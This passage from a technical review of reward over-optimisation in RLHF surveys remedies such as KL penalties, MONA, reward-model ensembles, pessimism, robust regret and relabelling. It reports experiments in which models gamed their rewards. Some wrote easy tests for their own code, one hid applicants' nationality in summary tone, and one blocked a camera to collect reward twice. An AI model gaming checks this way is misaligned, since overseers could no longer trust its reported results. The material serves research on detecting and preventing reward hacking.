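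In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability s, independently of the others, and safe outcomes are worth 1 while unsafe ones are worth 0. Each outcome is also attainable with probability a, and the designer does not know which ones are. The argument has four steps:

1. Divide the outcomes at random into 1/a groups, and suppose that only one group turns out to be attainable.
2. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward.
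3. Without information about the true reward, this outcome is safe with probability s. Raising the probability to V takes at least as many bits as the KL divergence, with logarithms to base 2, between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that does so with probability s.
4. The designer does not know which group will be attainable, so the proxy needs a good top choice in every group. The groups are independent, so their costs add up.

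The proxy must therefore contain at least

(1/a) × [ V log₂(V/s) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − s)) ] bits.

If one outcome in a million is safe and the designer wants a 90% chance of safety, the bracketed term is about 17.5 bits. If one outcome in a million is attainable, the total is 17.5 million bits. A labelled comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 17.5 million comparisons if they were the only source of information. The general theorem has the same form, but it replaces a with the highest attainability of any outcome and s with a figure slightly above the value of optimising an unrelated goal.

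Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic cases are far worse. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole record of what the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to specify, and a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. The terabyte figure is probably too high, because the theorem counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits can be enough to identify a safe one in a shared list.

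The weakest assumption is that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. Real reward models generalise, and they start from networks that have already learned a lot about human preferences from text. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. The bound then depends on how often the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. But if a group contains 10 million outcomes, each attainable independently with a probability of one in a million, the agent can almost always reach at least one, and the bound falls from 17.5 million bits to about 17.5. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how strongly the attainability of similar outcomes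 is correlated, which nobody has measured.

### The Goldilocks theorem

A designer who can't supply enough information for a safe proxy might still get good results from a poor one by using a weaker optimiser. Marklund and colleagues prove a theorem about this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best before anyone knows the environment or the true reward. It then maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from that starting distribution. At λ = 0 the agent keeps the starting distribution, and a larger λ means more optimisation pressure. They show that for any limit on the information in the proxy, however small, some proxy within the limit and some positive λ give a higher average true reward than the starting distribution. The only other condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in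 true value.

The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true reward plus independent noise. A small enough η keeps the information below any limit. As with the KL penalty, the covariance between the proxy and the true reward determines whether average true reward rises. The noise adds nothing to this covariance, so it equals η times the variance of the true reward, which is positive.

The theorem doesn't assume independent rewards, so the main objection to the bound on bits doesn't apply to it. But the improvement it guarantees is very small. Suppose two starting policies are worth 0 and 1, and η is 0.1. At λ = 0.1, average true reward rises from 0.5 to only about 0.5025. The theorem guarantees only some improvement on the starting point, although the paper's summary says that the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes".

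The theorem also does not help a designer find the right pressure or proxy. The proxy in the proof is a noisy copy of the true reward, which a real designer does not have. If the designer's proxy had a negative covariance with true value among the starting policies, even slight pressure would do harm. The theorem limits capability through a KL penalty, so it supports a KL budget more directly than it supports a smaller network.

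### Rewarding one step at a time

Shortening the planning horizon targets exploits that take several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, distinguish these from single-step exploits, such as flattering a user. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and with the rewards that follow:

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

MONA sets the discount factor γ to 0, so later rewards don't affect how training updates the current action. This alone would discourage useful preparation, so an overseer adds an approval score that estimates how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

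The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on programming problems. The model first wrote tests, which earned reward for being valid and correct, and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests because they made the second reward easier to earn. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on held-out tests. Under MONA, an easy test earned no more than a thorough one. Measured reward was lower than under ordinary training and performance on the held-out tests was higher, even though both methods used the same rewards. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which may have affected what it learned.

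In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions got much worse when the researchers changed only the stated nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on it.

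The third experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent in a small grid world earned a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. An agent with a long horizon pushed one block in front of the camera and then collected the reward twice. With accurate approval scores, a horizon of one step was enough to do the task properly. With noisy scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it blocked the camera if the horizon was too long. Some intermediate horizon worked even when the noise was large. The best amount of this kind of slack therefore depends on how good the overseer's foresight is.

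Approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by passing the summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and scoring the resulting loan decision, the model again learned to signal nationality through tone. MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the stored answer.

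The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts first thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably have prevented AlphaGo from learning that move. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring was enough. They present it as preparation for agents whose plans people cannot evaluate. MONA is most attractive where the final reward is easy to corrupt and an overseer can judge each step.

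### Measuring unused capacity

The number of parameters is easy to report, but it is a poor measure of how well a policy can exploit a proxy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of the same network with more reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* gives the exploit rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The two models have the same number of parameters, so the difference must come from training.

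Restricting the number of parameters that training can change may not limit optimisation much either. Low-rank adaptation freezes a network's weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix, as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 correction has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that in reinforcement learning this method performs about as well as full training, even at the lowest ranks. One explanation is that reinforcement learning supplies little information. A pass/fail reward gives at most one bit per answer, so 100,000 answers give at most 100,000 bits, which is less than the 131,072 bits that 8,192 16-bit numbers can store. These results concern performance, not over-optimisation, but they suggest that a low rank would not stop a policy from learning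 a simple exploit.

A better measure of unused capacity is how much proxy reward the restriction prevents the policy from gaining. An experimenter can train the largest available policy until its proxy reward stops rising, do the same with the restricted policy, and express the difference in standard deviations of the reference policy's proxy reward. If the first gains 5 standard deviations and the second gains 3.5, the restriction leaves 1.5 unused. This measure also works for restrictions that don't change the parameter count, such as coarser actions, poorer observations and shorter horizons. The experimenter should then plot each policy's change in gold reward from its starting point against KL, because a smaller policy usually starts with a lower gold reward.

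A policy with a low hacking rate may still be able to hack. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was hacking about 40% of the time and switched its reward from the flawed tests to the complete ones. Its hacking rate fell to 3%. But when they showed it planted hacks and questioned it directly, it still recognised in about 73% of cases that the solution was wrong, that the flawed tests would accept it, and why. When they brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, the hacking rate climbed to 25% in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps the first time.

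## Improving the proxy instead of holding back

Slack leaves the proxy unchanged. A team could instead spend the same effort making the proxy more accurate, or making it give lower scores to answers when there is little evidence about their quality. Either change could raise the peak of the true reward curve, whereas stopping optimisation at the right time can only reach the existing peak.

### Three ways to combine reward models

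A team can train the policy on the combined score of several reward models, called an ensemble, as well as using disagreement among them as a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score (the worst case), and the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose five models score one answer 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 4.0, and score a second answer 1.3, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.5. The fifth model probably overrates some feature of the first answer.

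| Rule | First answer | Second answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth model alone | 4.0 | 1.5 | First |
| Mean | 1.6 | 1.4 | First |
| Worst case | 0.8 | 1.3 | Second |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.87 | 1.40 | Second |

Averaging dilutes the fifth model's error but doesn't remove it, so a policy can still exploit one faulty model. The variance rule removes it here, but λ can be set too high. At λ = 1, the first answer would score 0.14, which is lower than any of the five models' scores for it. The right λ also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

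The worst-case rule has a different weakness, because the zero of each model's scale is arbitrary. If one model's scores all sat 2 points below the others', that model would always set the minimum. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoid this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

### Why two ensemble experiments disagree

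Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design. A 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. In the main experiment, each proxy had 44 million parameters.

With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. The worst-case and variance rules showed no over-optimisation, but averaging the models' rewards did when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the worst-case and variance rules still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. Most of the benefit of ensembling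 came from the first four models.

Those percentages compare the ends of the sweeps, so part of the gain may come from avoiding a decline that stopping earlier would also have avoided.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks. They trained language models from scratch, five at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each one five times to produce reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members all came from one pretrained network with ensembles whose members each came from a different one. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

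In best-of-n on summaries, the largest single reward models achieved an average win rate of 85.3% over the reference policy. Averaging five models with shared pretraining raised it to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. After reinforcement learning, however, Eisenstein and colleagues found exploits that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

- About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data.
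- Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers.

The two studies' results probably differ because their reward models made different kinds of error. Small networks fitted to randomly flipped labels make errors that vary with the seed, and an ensemble cancels many of those. But human raters' slight preference for longer summaries is in every member's training data, so all the members extrapolate it in the same direction. The gold model in the first study also both labelled the data and scored the result, so any bias it had toward lists would have counted as quality.

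Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, as an ensemble grows, the true reward of a policy trained on its mean converges to that of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models the training process could produce. The difference shrinks like 1/√n for n models. If that average equals the true reward, the policy's performance approaches what training on the true reward would achieve, but otherwise the error the models share remains. For example, if each model's independent error has a standard deviation of 1 and the shared error has one of 0.5, the standard deviation of the ensemble's total error is 1.12 with one model, 0.67 with five and 0.55 with twenty, and it stays above 0.5 however many models are added.

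The guarantee is also weak under strong optimisation. With scores between −1 and 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the constant in the bound could be as large as 5 billion.

Ensembles take more compute to train and run, although *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three output heads reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models. Heads that share a network are also likely to share its mistakes, so this design probably reduces the diversity that helped in the pretraining experiment.

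### Pessimism as selective slack

The worst-case and variance rules are examples of pessimism, which lowers the score of answers whose estimated reward is uncertain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes a basic case in which one answer has a slightly higher estimated reward than another, but the estimate is much less certain. Ordinary training still favours the first answer because it ignores this uncertainty.

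For best-of-n, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) selects the answer with the highest value of

r(y) − λ × u(y),

where u(y) is an estimate of uncertainty that should be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards, and derives the adjusted score from one principle instead of choosing a rule by hand. If the principle is to guard against distributions close to the estimated one in KL, the standard result for an ensemble is

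−(1/θ) × log( average of e^(−θ rᵢ) ).

This is close to the mean when θ is small and approaches the worst case when θ is large. At θ = 1, the first answer in the example scores 1.20 and the second 1.40, so the second ranks higher.

Pessimism is a form of slack because the policy gives up proxy reward it could have had. In the example, choosing the second answer gives up 0.2 of the mean score. The KL penalty is a special case of pessimism, since setting u(y) to log(π(y)/π₀(y)) gives the adjusted reward from the section on penalties. That version treats every departure from the reference policy as equally doubtful. A better estimate of uncertainty would let the policy move far from the reference policy where the reward model is reliable and hold it back elsewhere, which could raise the curve.

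A pessimistic rule penalises unfamiliar good answers along with exploits. It also fails when the reward model is confidently wrong, as happened when the ensembles scored lists.

### Robust regret

Worst-case training can be too cautious because it protects a policy against reward functions under which every policy would do badly. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) minimise worst-case regret instead. Regret is how much less reward the policy gets than the best policy would get under the same reward function.

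Suppose three answers have proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the true rewards may differ from these by a total of 2. The policy with the best worst-case value gives each answer a third of the time, so it ignores the proxy. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives them 53%, 43% and 3% of the time, so it still favours the answers that the proxy ranks higher. If the proxy ranks all the answers correctly, minimising worst-case regret never earns less true reward than maximising worst-case value.

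In training, the method adds a bonus to high-scoring answers that the policy rarely gives, and it allows for larger errors as the policy moves away from the reference. The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with five seeds per method. The baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same question.

| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak, in nats |
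|---|---|---|
| Robust regret, full method | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Robust regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 29 |
| Ensemble, penalised for disagreement | 1.00 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| Robust worst-case value | 0.79 | 33 |

The 13% gap is between peaks, so stopping GRPO at the right time would not have closed it. This is good evidence that the method gives a higher curve, at least for this small policy. The training objective contained no KL penalty, so the result doesn't show whether the method improves on a tuned one. The method also relied on true-reward data, since Wang, Liu and Blanchet used a stronger reward model's scores to set the initial error allowance and tune the other settings.

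### Advantage-sign robustness

GRPO and its variants give each answer an advantage, calculated as its score minus the average score of its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward model gets the sign wrong, training can reinforce a bad answer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how much the reward model would have to change before the sign flipped.

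A reward model's last layer calculates the score as a weighted sum of internal features. The smallest change in those weights that could flip the sign of advantage A is

Δ = |A| / (distance of the answer's features from the group average).

Training then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.6, but their features lie 2 and 10 units from the average. Their Δ values are 0.3 and 0.06. With ε = 0.1, the first advantage shrinks by a third, to 0.4. The second becomes −0.4, so training makes that answer less likely even though the reward model scored it above average.

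The table shows how often a gold judge preferred the policy's answer to a human-written one. The ensemble used three smaller reward models so that its total capacity would be similar to the single model's.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant | Ensemble | Sign robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
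| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The gains are largest where ordinary training did badly. There was no gain for Qwen 1.5B summaries, where behaviour-supported regularisation did best, at 78.3%. At similar total capacity, the ensemble did worse than the single reward model on all four summary tasks and better on both instruction tasks, although most of the ensemble results come from one seed.

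Ono and colleagues also varied the KL penalty for the smallest policy. At a weight of 0.001, gold reward collapsed with or without sign robustness. At 0.005 and 0.01, sign robustness did better than the penalty alone. The 60.0% and 21.0% in the first row are the results at 0.01, the heaviest penalty in the comparison, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap. The comparison with early stopping is better evidence. The ordinary run's gold reward peaked near 100 nats, and that peak was lower than the sign-robust run's final gold reward, so sign robustness beat even perfect early stopping of the ordinary run. It added almost nothing to the training time.

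### Fresh labels during training

Relabelling reduces the gaps in the reward model's training, whereas the methods so far work around them. The first reward model is trained on the reference policy's answers, few of which are very good. In the usual remedy, which *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes as effective but expensive and slow, people compare answers from the current policy, the team retrains the reward model on their choices, and policy training resumes.

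In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a gold reward model in place of human raters. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. After one round, gold reward fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL when each round restarted from the reference policy.

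Pooling the labels from every round worked best, partly because it provided four times as much data. But a reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, so labels on the current policy's answers helped even without more data. Pooling takes more compute, because the four reward models together process ten rounds' worth of comparisons instead of four.

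The reference policy was the most reliable starting point for each round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, and their mean gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every design.

Wang, Tian and colleagues warn in their survey that policies and evaluators trained alternately often develop the same blind spots. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that retraining a reward model on known exploits did not prevent hacking.

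Their own method adds penalties to the proxy reward during training. Every five steps, a language model reviews 32 of the policy's answers for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to score highly, and may write one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every answer against the current list of penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 points from the reward. Without the penalties, about 60% of a counselling model's replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story from a creative-writing model contained the word "galactic".

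| Benchmark score | Reward model only, peak | Reward model only, final | With penalties, peak | With penalties, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The peaks rose on both tasks, so the penalties did more than delay the decline. Baldo and colleagues did not compare these penalties with a range of KL penalties.

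### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Effect on the reward curve | What it requires | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Mostly moves along it | A setting near the peak | Every flaw in the proxy |
| Ensemble mean | Can raise it if the members' errors differ | Several reward models | Shared errors, and extreme errors by one member |
| Worst case or variance penalty | Mixed results | Several reward models on a common scale | Shared errors, and lost good answers of unusual kinds |
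| Robust regret | Raised it in one small policy | An estimate of the proxy's error | Errors larger than the estimate |
| Sign robustness | Raised it where tested against early stopping | Access to the reward model's last layer, and some KL penalty | Confident errors |
| Fresh labels | Raises it, with little gain after three rounds | New comparisons and retraining each round | Biases the labellers share |
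| Written penalties | Raised it on two tasks | A strong language model, and a judge for every answer | Bad habits the language model does not notice |

To choose how to improve the proxy, a team can have people rate a few hundred of the policy's highest-scoring answers. If the raters dislike answers that several reward models score differently, an ensemble or another pessimistic method may be enough. If the reward models all give high scores to answers the raters dislike, the team needs fresh labels. If the raters reward the wrong thing, none of these fixes will help much, and holding back is safer.

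No published study appears to have compared slack with proxy repair using equal resources. Coste and colleagues compared an ensemble of five reward models with a KL penalty that used only one. Ono and colleagues matched capacity, but they compared an ensemble with a single model rather than with slack. The relabelling study used new labels in later rounds, but did not test using those labels to choose a better stopping point for the first round. A fair test would use the roughly 17,000 human comparisons needed to find the best checkpoint in one group of runs, use the same number to retrain the reward model in another group, and then compare the true reward of the final policies.
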